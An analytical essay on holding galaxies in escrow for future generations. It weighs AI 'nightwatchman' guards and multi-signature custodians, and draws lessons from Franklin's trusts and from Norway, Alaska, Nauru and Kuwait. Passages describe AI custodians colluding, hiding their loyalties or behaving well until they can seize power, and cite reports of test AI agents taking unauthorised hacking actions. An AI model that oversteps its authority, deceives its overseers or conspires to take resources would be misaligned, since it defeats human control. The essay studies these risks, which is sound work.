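Likavčan argues that parties who create reserves are taking a side, though reserves can seem neutral, because conservation is one kind of construction. Nature reserves on Earth are artificial, since people design them, pass laws to protect them and pay for enforcement.

Likavčan also disputes the idea that human contact spoils a world while natural contact doesn't. Planets exchange material naturally. A piece of Mars was found in Antarctica in 1984, and samples from the asteroid Bennu contain 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses. Sullivan accepts that such exchanges happen, but treats human interference as different because it disrupts what the philosopher Holmes Rolston called "nature's project".

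Likavčan is right that drawing a line between humans and nature takes an argument. But the fact that nature moves rocks between planets doesn't show that people may do the same. Asteroids also cause mass extinctions, and nobody thinks people may therefore cause them. Likavčan doesn't claim that whatever nature does is permissible for people, and favors judging risks and benefits case by case instead of an absolute ban.

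The stronger defence of a temporary reserve is its quasi-option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. This does not support a permanent reserve, which removes later choices just as settlement does.

Like the residual, a temporary reserve needs a default in case the judges never decide. One compromise would open seven of the 15 temporarily reserved galaxies, close another seven for good, and settle the last by lottery.

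## Who could hold the withheld resources and enforce the terms?

Suppose a custodian holds 70 galaxies in escrow for the hedonists, the religious tradition and the conservationists. It has to keep everyone out, check whether the release condition is met, hand over the galaxies on time, refuse improper demands, and accept legitimate amendments to the terms.

The last two tasks are the hardest to combine, because an improper demand can look exactly like a legitimate amendment. If a majority of voters on Earth tells the custodian to give the whole residual to the hedonists, the voters may be correcting a mistake in the original terms or taking the other two groups' shares. The custodian can't protect a minority if it always obeys such votes, but it has to obey some of them for mistakes to be corrected.

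The strongest state could start guarding the escrow at once, but it would also be a claimant. A body that all the parties controlled would be more impartial, but it could do little about a party that launched its probes anyway. Human trustees die and hand over to successors, and even the oldest trusts and endowments have lasted for centuries, not millions of years. People also couldn't guard billions of galaxies. The few detailed proposals therefore rely on AI systems.

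### Why punishment comes too late

Forethought argues that punishing theft afterwards, as states do on Earth, would not deter it between galaxies. If a thief occupied an escrowed galaxy as far away as Andromeda, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take slightly longer to get there. The thief would have had about 5 million years to use the galaxy and build defences. If defenders in space have the advantage, which would make a first division of resources last, the thief would probably defeat the force and keep the galaxy.

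The neighbours may not send a force, because fighting uses up resources and each of them would do better to strengthen its own defences and leave the war to others.

Some crimes would leave nobody to punish them. Forethought points to Jordan Stone's catalogue of ways, all scientifically uncertain, in which one reckless civilisation might destroy every other within its reach. One is false vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before the bubble did.

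Distance also makes promises hard to enforce. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. Computers running hedonium probably look similar from a distance to computers running copies of Earl, so Andy can cheat by running hedonium instead. Even if Earl eventually finds out and stops making hedonium, Andy has already had millions of years of it. The trades that make *Stratified Utopia* attractive would often need someone at both ends to check that each side keeps its promise.

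### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposes putting an AI guard on every probe that leaves the solar system. The guard is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. The *AI 2040* supplement mentions the idea in passing, and Forethought develops it into a plan.

People would first choose the guards' design and rules. This might mean delaying the launches to allow time for reflection, and because a more advanced civilisation would know better which dangers the guards had to prevent.

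Each guard would monitor industrial growth and the creation of any new superintelligent AI, so that it stayed stronger than anyone else in its colony. Any new AI of this kind would have to share the guard's aims or lack the power to interfere with it. The guard would also inspect how people used computers and other resources, since someone could otherwise create enormous suffering inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

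Later probes would carry copies of the guard, so enforcement would spread as fast as settlement. The guard would also stop launches that broke any agreed rules against wasteful racing.

Beyond the narrow code, the guards could enforce contracts for people who want to trade. Earl and Andy could name them as enforcers, and the guard in Andromeda would then check that Andy was running the promised Earls. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that the guards might collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as research or defence against aliens.

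The guards would accept updates from legitimate authorities. For instance, every guard would adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it, and the guards would learn what to watch for if a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe.

Forethought wants all this to work with 100% reliability, because small risks add up across so many settlements. It accepts that nobody can build perfectly reliable machines today, but thinks that backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties may eventually make them possible.

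The plan is mainly meant to protect property that already has an owner. To hold a galaxy in escrow, the guards would also need a rule that kept it closed until the release condition was met, and a way to learn that it had been met. If people on Earth made the decision, the news would reach a guard in Andromeda 2.5 million years later. Near the edge of the reachable universe, a message that left Earth too long after the probe would never arrive, because space is expanding. Each guard would therefore need a default to follow if no message came.

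Updates have a similar weakness. A digital signature can prove who sent an amendment, but not that the sender still deserves to be obeyed. Somebody might have seized the voting system on Earth, and a guard in Andromeda that asked for confirmation would wait 5 million years for an answer, perhaps from the same usurper. The parties could limit the damage by making some amendments much easier than others. For example, a warning about a new danger might take effect at once, while no message could change who was entitled to a galaxy, whoever signed it.

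### What the guards would cost the people they guard

Forethought concedes that a permanent code would block moral and social progress if it forbade too much and was hard to update. If it forbade too little or was too easy to update, people would evade it or rewrite it for their own purposes.

Forethought defends a narrow code on the grounds that the alternatives could lock in far more, such as a wave of hedonium that fills every galaxy or a single wise AI that makes all the important decisions in each star system. Compared with those, a narrow code may be close to the least that would prevent catastrophe. This defence depends on the catastrophes being possible. If physics rules out vacuum decay and racing wastes little, the guards would only need to prevent theft and extreme suffering. Those are still serious reasons to have guards, but they don't require perfect reliability.

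The guards would also have to watch people closely, perhaps monitoring every large industrial site in a star system. Forethought admits that this makes the future worse for anyone whose idea of freedom, self-government or privacy rules out such monitoring. It proposes different levels of surveillance for different crimes, since a few people evading galactic taxes would do little harm. But one hidden laboratory might be enough to trigger vacuum decay, so the guards would still have to watch closely enough to catch the worst crime.

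Keeping an escrowed galaxy empty avoids this problem, and a weaker guard could protect it. The guard would only have to detect and stop arriving probes, with no colony that might outgrow it and no private lives to inspect. This is a practical reason to keep settlers out of the residual completely instead of admitting them on provisional terms.

### Could the instructions survive?

An escrow might have to follow its terms for longer than any human institution has existed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make this technically feasible. They claim that people could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and that AGI-based institutions could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

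Preserving the text is the easier part, because machines can compare digital copies and repair the damaged ones. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted by accident each year, and a machine then restores all the copies to match the majority. With three copies, the chance of losing the text is about one in 3,400 a year. With 21 copies, it is about 3 in 10^17 a year, or roughly one in 30,000 over a trillion years.

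A treaty also needs interpreters, and human interpreters die. The parties could instead reload the treaty's original AI to interpret it, as a government might do to keep a constitution permanent. This would suit a minority that feared later generations would twist the words, but reformers might complain that the AI applied a meaning nobody accepted any more.

Error correction also preserves mistakes, so if the parties misunderstood the goals of the AI they stored, every restored copy would have the same wrong goals. Finnveden and colleagues apply their argument to a wide variety of values, so it would also explain how a cruel regime could last for a trillion years. An escrow needs the technology for only part of that time, since the parties can instruct the custodian when to hand over the galaxies and shut itself down.

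Reaching political agreement is a separate problem from technical feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create such an institution and let it defend itself. They explain how an agreement could last, but not how the parties could reach one.

### Several custodians

Forethought worries that if all the guards were identical, one bug could affect every settled star system at once. Different designs would reduce that danger, but each additional design makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw.

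Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every galaxy uses the same design, there is a 1% chance of losing them all. If 100 designs guard equal numbers of galaxies, there is a 63% chance that at least one design fails. Using 100 designs is still better against ordinary theft, because the average loss is the same and losing every galaxy is almost impossible. But it is much worse against vacuum decay, because one failure anywhere could destroy everything.

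Putting several designs in the same place avoids much of this conflict. If every probe carried three independent designs, and any of them could stop a dangerous experiment, all three would have to be flawed before anyone could carry it out, a one-in-a-million chance. The drawback is more false alarms, since any one of the three could also stop a harmless experiment.

Releasing an escrow involves the same choice between two kinds of error. Suppose five custodians guard a galaxy, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, either because of a flaw or because someone has taken control of it. A corrupt custodian approves improper releases and refuses proper ones. If a release needs three signatures, an improper one succeeds when at least three custodians are corrupt:

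10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9%

| Signatures needed | Chance that an improper release succeeds | Chance that a proper release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single custodian would have a 10% chance of making each error, so the three-signature rule makes both errors less than a tenth as likely. Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates improper releases, but it also lets one corrupt custodian block the galaxy's release.

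How many signatures to require depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If proper and improper requests are equally common, four signatures are better than three when an improper release is more than nine times as bad as blocking a proper one. Five are better than four only when it is more than 729 times as bad. An improper release is usually worse because it is final, while the parties can try again after a refusal. But a refusal may also be final if they have no way to replace a stubborn custodian.

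All this protection depends on independence. Five copies of one AI system are either all sound or all corrupt, so both errors have a 10% chance under any signature rule. Even a small chance of a shared flaw can account for most of the risk. Suppose each custodian still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but this now includes a 2% chance of a flaw common to all five. The risk of an improper release rises from 0.9% to 2.5% under the three-signature rule, and from 0.001% to 2% under the five-signature rule. Requiring more signatures cannot reduce this risk below 2%.

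Having groups with rival values build one custodian each would make a shared flaw less likely, but it would also let each group make its custodian secretly loyal. Custodians that can talk to one another can also conspire. Any three of the five could approve a release to themselves and take about 23 of the 70 galaxies each. The calculation leaves out this possibility because it treats corruption as an accident that happens to each custodian independently.

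Over long periods, replacing corrupt custodians matters more than how many custodians there are. Suppose each of five custodians has a 0.1% chance of becoming corrupt every year. If nobody replaces the corrupt ones, there is a 74% chance that at least three are corrupt after 1,000 years. If the sound ones detect and replace any corrupt one every year, the chance that three ever become corrupt in the same year falls to about one in 100,000. The parties would then have to guard the power to replace custodians very carefully, since anyone who controlled it could replace the sound ones.

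The five would also have to stay fairly close together, because collecting three signatures from different galaxies could take millions of years. But if they shared a galaxy, one attacker might be able to reach them all.

### Strong enough to enforce, strong enough to take

*On Owning Galaxies* called it unimaginative to expect present property rights to survive, and its argument applies equally to custodians. It argues that property is a set of entries in government databases that somebody powerful has to back with force. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took their gold. A chief executive with a superintelligent AI loyal to him wouldn't resign just because the board had a legal right to remove him, and an AI loyal to nobody wouldn't care about that right either.

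The essay also argues that contracts probably wouldn't protect people from an AI that claimed to honour them, since the AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. In a society of many AI systems, the systems might find it convenient to respect one another's property, as countries do, without respecting the property of humans.

*Dos Capital*, a response to an essay on wealth after AGI, raises a similar doubt about scale. It questions why anyone should expect private property to survive "on the level of owning galaxies" when the essay advocates heavy taxes on wealth. It also calls it odd that the essay counts charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as possible owners of a growing share of capital.

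In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, one reply argues that property could survive, as one possibility among many. AI companies already try to train their systems to follow a written specification. Anyone who wanted a system to serve them instead would need help from the company's safety researchers and would have to get past its shareholders and the government. Someone about to become a trillionaire might not think the extra power worth the risk of prison. If the systems kept following the specification, they would help present institutions survive, and money and ownership could survive with them.

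Another participant answers that the whole company could turn its AI against everyone else without anyone having to deceive their colleagues. This matters more for an escrow, because the checks inside a company mainly protect insiders from one another, while almost all the beneficiaries would be outsiders, including people who don't exist yet. Rival parties would therefore have to help build the custodian. If they only received promises afterwards, their claims would be worth little.

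The essay is most persuasive about claims that exist now, such as shares in AI companies. It is less persuasive about an AI custodian whose own goals include the terms of the escrow, because that custodian wouldn't need an outside force to make it comply. But if its builders got those goals wrong, nobody could stop it. Forethought's plan requires the custodian to stay stronger than anyone around it, and if it ran its own factories and weapons, it wouldn't need the soldiers and tax collectors who can refuse a dictator's orders.

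The model of the deferred share can show how much trust this takes. It gave a galaxy a score of 0.5 if the parties divided it now and 0.9 if it reached its proper release. Suppose a treacherous custodian would take everything, including the galaxies already divided, and do nothing worthwhile with any of them. If *h* is the chance of treachery and *s* the share withheld, the average score is

*V* = (1 − *h*)(0.5 + 0.4*s*)

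If the parties withhold 70%, an escrow beats dividing everything without a custodian as long as *h* is below 36%. If they withhold only 10%, *h* has to be below about 7%. A smaller escrow needs a more trustworthy custodian because the whole universe is still at risk, while only the withheld share benefits from the wait. If an early division would need the same guards to enforce it, the parties would risk treachery either way, and could add an escrow without increasing that risk much.

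### How well current AI systems keep within limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the allegations and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

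According to KPBS, OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. If so, it would be harder to recruit five independent custodians. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents based on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case of its own by September. Custodians from different companies may therefore share weaknesses, so the number of companies is a poor measure of their independence.

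These incidents are weak evidence of how a system built decades from now, specifically to guard something, would behave. The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities, and straying outside a test is very different from seizing a galaxy. But a custodian's job is to stay within its authority, often when exceeding it would be useful, and current systems don't do this reliably even in evaluations that last days or weeks. The people in charge also made mistakes. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

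One advantage of AI custodians over human trustees is that people can test millions of copies before appointing any. If the true failure rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in 3 million independent trials would be about 5%. So seeing none would be good evidence that the rate is below one in a million, at least in situations like those tested.

The real situation would be unlike any trial, because the custodian would have a universe to gain. The parties could narrow the gap by expanding the resources under its guard in steps and checking for failures after each one. Going from the world's present energy use to the Sun's total output would take about 13 tenfold steps. The checks would catch incompetence and many honest mistakes, but they might miss a custodian that wanted the galaxies for itself, since it would have every reason to behave well until the last step. To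 rule that out, the parties would have to inspect its goals directly before giving it more power than they could take back.

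## What do endowments, perpetual trusts and sovereign wealth funds show?

For centuries, people have set money aside for later generations. They have tried release dates, spending limits and legally protected capital, and their records show how each of these can work or fail, although nobody has yet entrusted an AI custodian with resources on the scale of a galaxy.

### Franklin's release dates

In 1789 Benjamin Franklin added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. *The Last Will and Testament of Benjamin Franklin* required each city to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25, who would repay a tenth of the loan each year. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the other £31,000, which would grow to £4,061,000 after another century. The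 city would then get £1,061,000 and its state £3 million. Franklin attached no conditions to this final release, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

Boston's fund held $391,000 at the end of its first century, according to *The Last Page*, while HistoryNet puts Philadelphia's at roughly $100,000. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), recorded that $4,646,613 remained in Boston after the trust ended in 1991. A newspaper column by DeLeon (1993) reported $2,256,952 in Philadelphia. The table converts Franklin's forecast to dollars at about $4.44 to the pound, the rate at which the cities received the money.

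| | Forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first century | $582,000 | $391,000 | $100,000 |
| Average yearly growth to that point | 5% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| After the second century | $18 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

Boston missed its yearly target by less than half a percentage point, which left it a third short of the forecast sum after the first century. Philadelphia did far worse because it kept lending to people who didn't repay. A council report of 1837, reprinted in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, found that 109 of the 112 current borrowers had broken the terms. Nineteen had paid nothing, some for as long as 34 years, and it might already have been too late to sue on 58 of the loans.

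On paper the two funds were almost equal at that point. Philadelphia's would have been worth $23,627 if everyone had paid, and Boston's treasurer reported $24,326. But Boston had nearly all its money on deposit with an insurance company at about 5⅓%, because few craftsmen could find anyone to guarantee their loans. It made its last loan to a craftsman in 1886. Bruce Yenawine, a historian of the two trusts whom DeLeon interviewed, thought Philadelphia's lending was closer to what Franklin wanted. Franklin had told the trustees both to help young tradesmen and to make the money grow, and each city followed one instruction at the expense of the other. (Boston's reputation for prudence rests on the first century. After Philadelphia paid out most of its money in 1907, the remainder grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with 4.0% for Boston's.)

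The release dates held up much better than the loans, though the first payment took years to produce any benefit. Franklin's heirs sued for the money, and Swett, in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, says the suit delayed the division in Boston until 1894. Franklin had fixed the release date precisely, but he had named the town's selectmen as managers, and their office disappeared when Boston became a city. The city's aldermen turned out to have no authority over the fund, so a court had to appoint new managers. The technical school that the money paid for opened in 1908, 17 years after the release date.

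Fifty years later the school needed more money. In 1958 the state legislature, the city council and the mayor agreed to give it the whole remaining fund, 33 years early. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960). The judges accepted that the loans had ended, but held that Franklin also meant to make gifts to later generations, and that the city and state could not override this by agreeing to a change. In 1978 the court advised against another early transfer, this time to Boston University. When the trust expired, the court awarded the money to the city and the state. A later note on Nealon's (1993) report of that ruling says the outcome changed, and HistoryNet reports that the school eventually received the money.

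So a date held even though every official body entitled to the money wanted to break it, because a court with no claim to the money had the final say. But the fund lost more than a third of its purchasing power during the delay. Between 1959 and 1991 it grew from $1.58 million to $4.65 million, or 2.9 times, while consumer prices rose about 4.7 times. Students could still borrow from it in the meantime.

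### Norway's spending rule

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global has no release date. The state pays all its net cash flow from petroleum into the fund, and only Parliament can move money from it to the budget. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance explains in *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* that, under a guideline adopted in 2001, these transfers should over time follow the fund's expected return after inflation. If the fund actually earns 3% after inflation and the government spends 3% of it each year, the money can last indefinitely.

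Nothing in the constitution stops Parliament from spending more. The rule has lasted partly because most parties support it, and partly because it reduces the question to one percentage that anyone can check. The government originally used an expected return of 4%, then cut it to 3%, as IPE reported. The cut was easier because the budget was already drawing only about that much. In its draft budget for 2026, the government proposed drawing 579 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund (Energy Market Price, 2025).

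The rule has also been easy to obey because the fund has grown so much. IMF (2025) staff put its value in 2024 at about 490% of Norway's mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas. At that size, the 3% rule allows spending of nearly 15% of mainland output every year. Norwegian politicians have therefore been able to increase spending for two decades without breaking the rule. The IMF still worries that spending keeps rising and tends to do so most in good times, and says that changing the 3% figure would solve only part of the problem.

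The real test of Norway's spending rule would be a long fall in the fund's value, when the rule would require cuts. An escrow that released a fixed percentage of its remaining galaxies would require such cuts in every round, because each release would be smaller than the last. Norway's success is therefore weak evidence that parties would obey the escrow's rule.

### Alaska's protected capital

In 1976, Alaskans voted by about two to one to amend the state constitution to save part of the state's oil wealth. The amendment, which appears in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, sends at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income to a permanent fund, whose principal can be used only for investments that produce income. An ordinary law cannot change these rules, because two thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority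 of voters would have to agree. The corporation valued the whole fund at $89.3 billion, unaudited, at the end of April 2026.

The investment income has no such protection. It goes into an earnings reserve, which a simple majority of legislators can spend. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* criticizes this arrangement. Universal Asset Owners, citing the corporation, reports that the fund held $73.8 billion of principal and $12.5 billion in the earnings reserve at the end of 2025. State law currently allows a yearly draw of 5% of the fund's average value over five years, so the reserve holds roughly three years' draws. If bad markets or extra spending emptied it, the state could hold more than $70 billion that it could not lawfully spend. The trustees would prefer a constitutional limit on withdrawals from the fund as a whole.

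Since 1982 Alaska has also paid a yearly dividend to every eligible resident. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed it, wanted people to have a personal reason to defend the fund from politicians. His plan worked in 1999, when officials asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and about 83% said no.

But voters were defending their dividend as much as the fund. In 2016, as oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, which cut the payment from around $2,000 to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the veto because the legislature has to approve the money for dividends each year. The draw that The Alaska Current (2023) describes now pays for both dividends and public services, which compete for the money. Walker's successor won office in 2018 after promising much larger dividends.

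A custodian could build the same kind of support for an escrow by giving its beneficiaries a small regular income, perhaps from a few stars near Earth. They would notice a theft at once and have something to lose from it. They would also be the first to demand a larger income, and people who don't exist yet couldn't vote against them. Alaska's experience suggests that this income should come from a source whose size the recipients can't change by a simple majority.

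### How Nauru lost its fund

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, saved part of its income from phosphate mining in the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust. For a time, Nauru was one of the richest countries in the world per person, and around 1990 the trust held more than A$1 billion. When phosphate income fell, the government kept spending and covered the difference by drawing on the trust and borrowing. It also made poor investments, the best known being a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks, and lost more money to corruption.

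Borrowing caused much of the trust's loss. Nauru's government used the trust's property as security for its debts, and in 2004 receivers took control of the trust's most famous asset, a 52-storey office tower in Melbourne. The government had to wait for the phosphate to run out before it used the savings, but it could spend them early by borrowing against them. An escrow would therefore need to prohibit loans against future releases as well as early withdrawals. This is one argument for banning the use of galaxy shares as security, as the critic of *AI 2040* would.

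Dauvergne, in *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*, blames colonial mismanagement as well as greed and incompetence. Nauru has lost at least 80% of its original vegetation since mining began in the early 1900s, and it couldn't undo this when the money disappeared. An escrow of untouched galaxies at least avoids using up the resource and trusting someone to look after the proceeds.

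In 2015 Nauru set up a new fund to provide revenue after 2035, as described in IFSWF's *Intergenerational Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of Nauru*. The fund's *2024 Annual Report* gives net assets of A$351 million in June 2024. Nauru paid in A$21.7 million during the preceding year, and Australia, Taiwan and New Zealand together added about A$7.4 million. The foreign money is a modest part of the total, but it gives the donor governments, which can't spend the fund, a reason to monitor those that can. The old trust had no such monitor, because the minister responsible for it belonged to the cabinet that wanted the money. The new fund hasn't yet faced a crisis like the one that emptied the old trust.

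### Kuwait's fund during the invasion

A 1976 decree created Kuwait's Future Generations Fund and gave it at least 10% of state revenue each year. When Iraq occupied the country in August 1990, most of the savings were abroad, and Kuwait had an investment office in London that could manage them. The United States and Britain froze Kuwaiti assets so that Iraq couldn't claim them. According to the Kuwait Investment Authority's *About KIA*, the London office then acted as the finance ministry and helped pay for liberation and rebuilding. Outside estimates suggest that Kuwait's foreign reserves fell from around $100 billion to less than half that.

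That very large early release is hard to object to. Saving for future Kuwaitis made little sense if there would be no Kuwait. Kuwait also resumed saving afterwards (Wilson, Fennell and colleagues, 1997, *Kuwait*). An escrow may need a similar exception for emergencies, but whoever decides what counts as an emergency could use it to empty the escrow. In Kuwait's case, the facts were beyond dispute, and the money was in countries that wanted the exiled government to have it.

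Keeping its assets abroad protected the fund from Iraq's invasion but not from its own managers. In the early 1990s the London office lost several billion dollars on investments in Spain, and an English court later found that a former chairman of the office and others had conspired to take hundreds of millions. In 2020 Kuwait's parliament also weakened the saving rule by stopping the automatic transfer in years when the budget is in deficit.

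An escrow holding nearly everything within reach would have no place like London to keep assets outside the territory, so anyone who seized the territory would have the assets too. The nearest substitute might be a region whose guards took no orders from Earth, but then nobody on Earth could correct those guards.

### Why the law limits control by the dead

In the seventeenth century, English judges began to limit how far ahead an owner could tie up property. Under the classic rule against perpetuities, a gift to a future person is void unless it is certain from the start that the question of who gets it will be settled no later than 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the gift takes effect. Suppose a woman leaves a farm to the first of her descendants to walk on Mars. The gift fails even if her granddaughter gets there next year, because when the woman died it was possible that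 no descendant would get there for 300 years.

A private trust for "whichever value system people favour after 1,000 years of reflection" would fail in the same way. Many places have since relaxed the rule. England now allows 125 years for most new trusts, and some American states allow 1,000 years or have no limit.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left a will that kept within the rule but alarmed Parliament. It set aside about £600,000 to accumulate until the death of the last of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons who were alive or already conceived when he died. Certain male descendants would then receive everything. The courts upheld the will because the accumulation would last no longer than the permitted lives. At 5% annual growth, the money would have exceeded £10 million by 1856, when the last of those sons, grandsons and great-grandsons died, and some of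 Thellusson's contemporaries feared that it would become far larger.

Parliament responded in 1800 with a law that generally prevented new trusts from accumulating income for more than 21 years after the owner's death. Lawsuits and management costs consumed so much of the Thellusson fortune that the heirs reportedly received little more than the original sum.

English law has since reversed the priorities of 1800. An Act of 2009 lifted the limit on accumulation for most private trusts but generally kept a 21-year limit for charities, so someone who copied Franklin's plan in England today would generally reach the limit after 21 years. Franklin's heirs raised a similar objection to his plan in the 1890s. In *Franklin's Estate*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court was willing to assume for the sake of argument that the accumulation was illegal, but the heirs still lost. A lower court told them that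 a charity may last forever.

Thellusson and Franklin both made people wait, but Thellusson also dictated who would benefit, while Franklin let the people of 1991 decide how to use the money. The usual objection to control by the dead is that they know less than the living and can't be persuaded to change their minds. This is a strong objection to permanent reserves and unalterable floor shares, but a much weaker one to a residual that later people will be free to assign. Those people could still object to having to wait.

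### When a purpose fails

Courts can also replace a charitable trust's purpose with a similar one if the original becomes impossible or impracticable, under a doctrine called cy-près. Francis Jackson, for example, left money in his will to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery had ended by the time a Massachusetts court considered the will in 1867, so the court allowed the money to go towards educating people who had been enslaved.

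That is what a custodian should do when a purpose becomes obsolete. But the same judgment struck down Jackson's bequest to the women's rights movement, because the court held that changing the law to give women the vote was not a charitable purpose. Jackson was ahead of the judges on that question, and their power to correct donors did not help them see it. If custodians interpret an escrow's purpose by the standards of their own time, they may likewise reject an outlook that is unfamiliar to them.

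Cy-près also does little when a purpose is still possible but much worse than the alternatives. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million for the benefit of Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. After her death in 1975, their value rose to more than $300 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a court refused because the money could still be used in Marin. Donors would have little reason to trust a court that allowed changes whenever it saw a better use, and the parties to an escrow would have the same worry about a custodian. They might therefore state at the start how much better a new use would have to be before the custodian could adopt it.

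The judges in Franklin's case insisted that only courts could decide whether a trust's purpose had failed, and they barred the state legislature, which represented one of the claimants, from redirecting the money. An escrow could likewise give the power to revise its purposes to a body that receives nothing from any revision. Such a body would be hard to find if the escrow held nearly all the resources within reach.

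### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell, who modelled patient and impatient funders, has argued that some donors should invest their money for a very long time before giving it away. Investors earn a return for waiting, partly because most people want things sooner. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can collect that return without minding the wait. Later donors may also know more about how to do good.

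A simple formula shows what the argument requires. Suppose a donation does one unit of good today. If the donor invests it for *T* years, the expected good becomes

*e*^((*r* − *c* − *h*)*T*)

Here *r* is the yearly return after inflation, *c* is the yearly rise in the cost of doing the same amount of good, and *h* is the yearly risk of losing the money or having it go to a worthless purpose. If these are 5%, 2% and 1%, waiting 200 years multiplies the expected good by about 55. If *h* rises to 3.5%, waiting that long reduces the expected good by nearly two thirds.

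Franklin's fund gained less from waiting than the dollar figures suggest. If Boston had left both releases invested, the fund would have grown by about 2.9% a year after inflation, based on HistoryNet's estimate of what £1,000 was worth, multiplying the original gift about 300 times over two centuries. But the American economy grew by nearly 4% a year over the same period, so Franklin's share of the country's resources would still have shrunk. Trustees who had owned a broad range of company shares might have kept up, but nobody could have known in 1791 which country's companies to own.

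The most obvious objection is that governments can seize the assets. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their property, some of which donors had given centuries before. A charity that owned a tenth of the economy would be a tempting target, as would a large escrow. Governments can also restrict saving without confiscating anything. American private foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would stop the fund in the example from growing.

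Drift in purpose is harder to judge. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that its staff showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had created its money. He saw this as drift, though the staff may have seen it as progress. The formula doesn't help decide between these views, because *h* counts only changes that make the money worthless. The trustees of a patient fund need enough freedom to learn, but a donor who fears drift will want to deny them that freedom.

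Some donors also think the present is unusually important. If the next few decades settle how the far future goes, money that becomes available in 2200 will come too late to influence it. This objection applies less to an escrow, which is meant to keep the choice open until then.

### Where the comparison fails

An invested fund can grow enough to make up for the risk of losing it, but a galaxy in escrow stays the same size. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being lost each year, and so a 13% chance of surviving 200 years. A fund whose value to its beneficiaries grew 3% a year would be worth about 370 times as much if it survived, so waiting would be worthwhile on average. For the galaxy, only better decisions about its use could make up for the risk.

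Under the deferred-share model, the parties should wait only if the total risk of seizure is below 57%. With a 1% yearly risk, the total would reach that limit after about 84 years. Waiting 10,000 years would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were below about one in 12,000. Investment returns could still justify charitable trusts with a much higher yearly risk.

All these funds depended on a state stronger than their trustees. A Massachusetts court could stop the city from taking Franklin's money, and American and British law kept Kuwait's savings from Iraq. Monasteries had no such protection when the state itself wanted their land. The parties to an escrow would have to build an enforcer as well as the escrow itself. Replacing human trustees was easy by comparison. In Boston, a court appointed nine new managers in 1904.

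The record is also very short. Franklin's two trusts ran for a combined 400 years without a total loss. Even if the two cases were typical and independent, by a standard statistical rule this would be good evidence only that the yearly risk of total loss was below about 0.75%. At a yearly risk of 0.75%, an institution would have less than one chance in 1,800 of lasting a thousand years.

Franklin's trusts and Nauru's aren't typical. People study Franklin's partly because they lasted. Suppose donors had founded 1,000 trusts in 1790, each with a 2% chance of failing every year. About 18 would have survived 200 years, and a historian who looked only at those 18 would find no failures. Their founders might look unusually wise even if they had just been lucky. Nauru's trust is famous because it failed, and a huge loss attracts more writers than a small fund that faded away. A fair test would start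 with a complete list of the funds that existed at some early date and follow them all.

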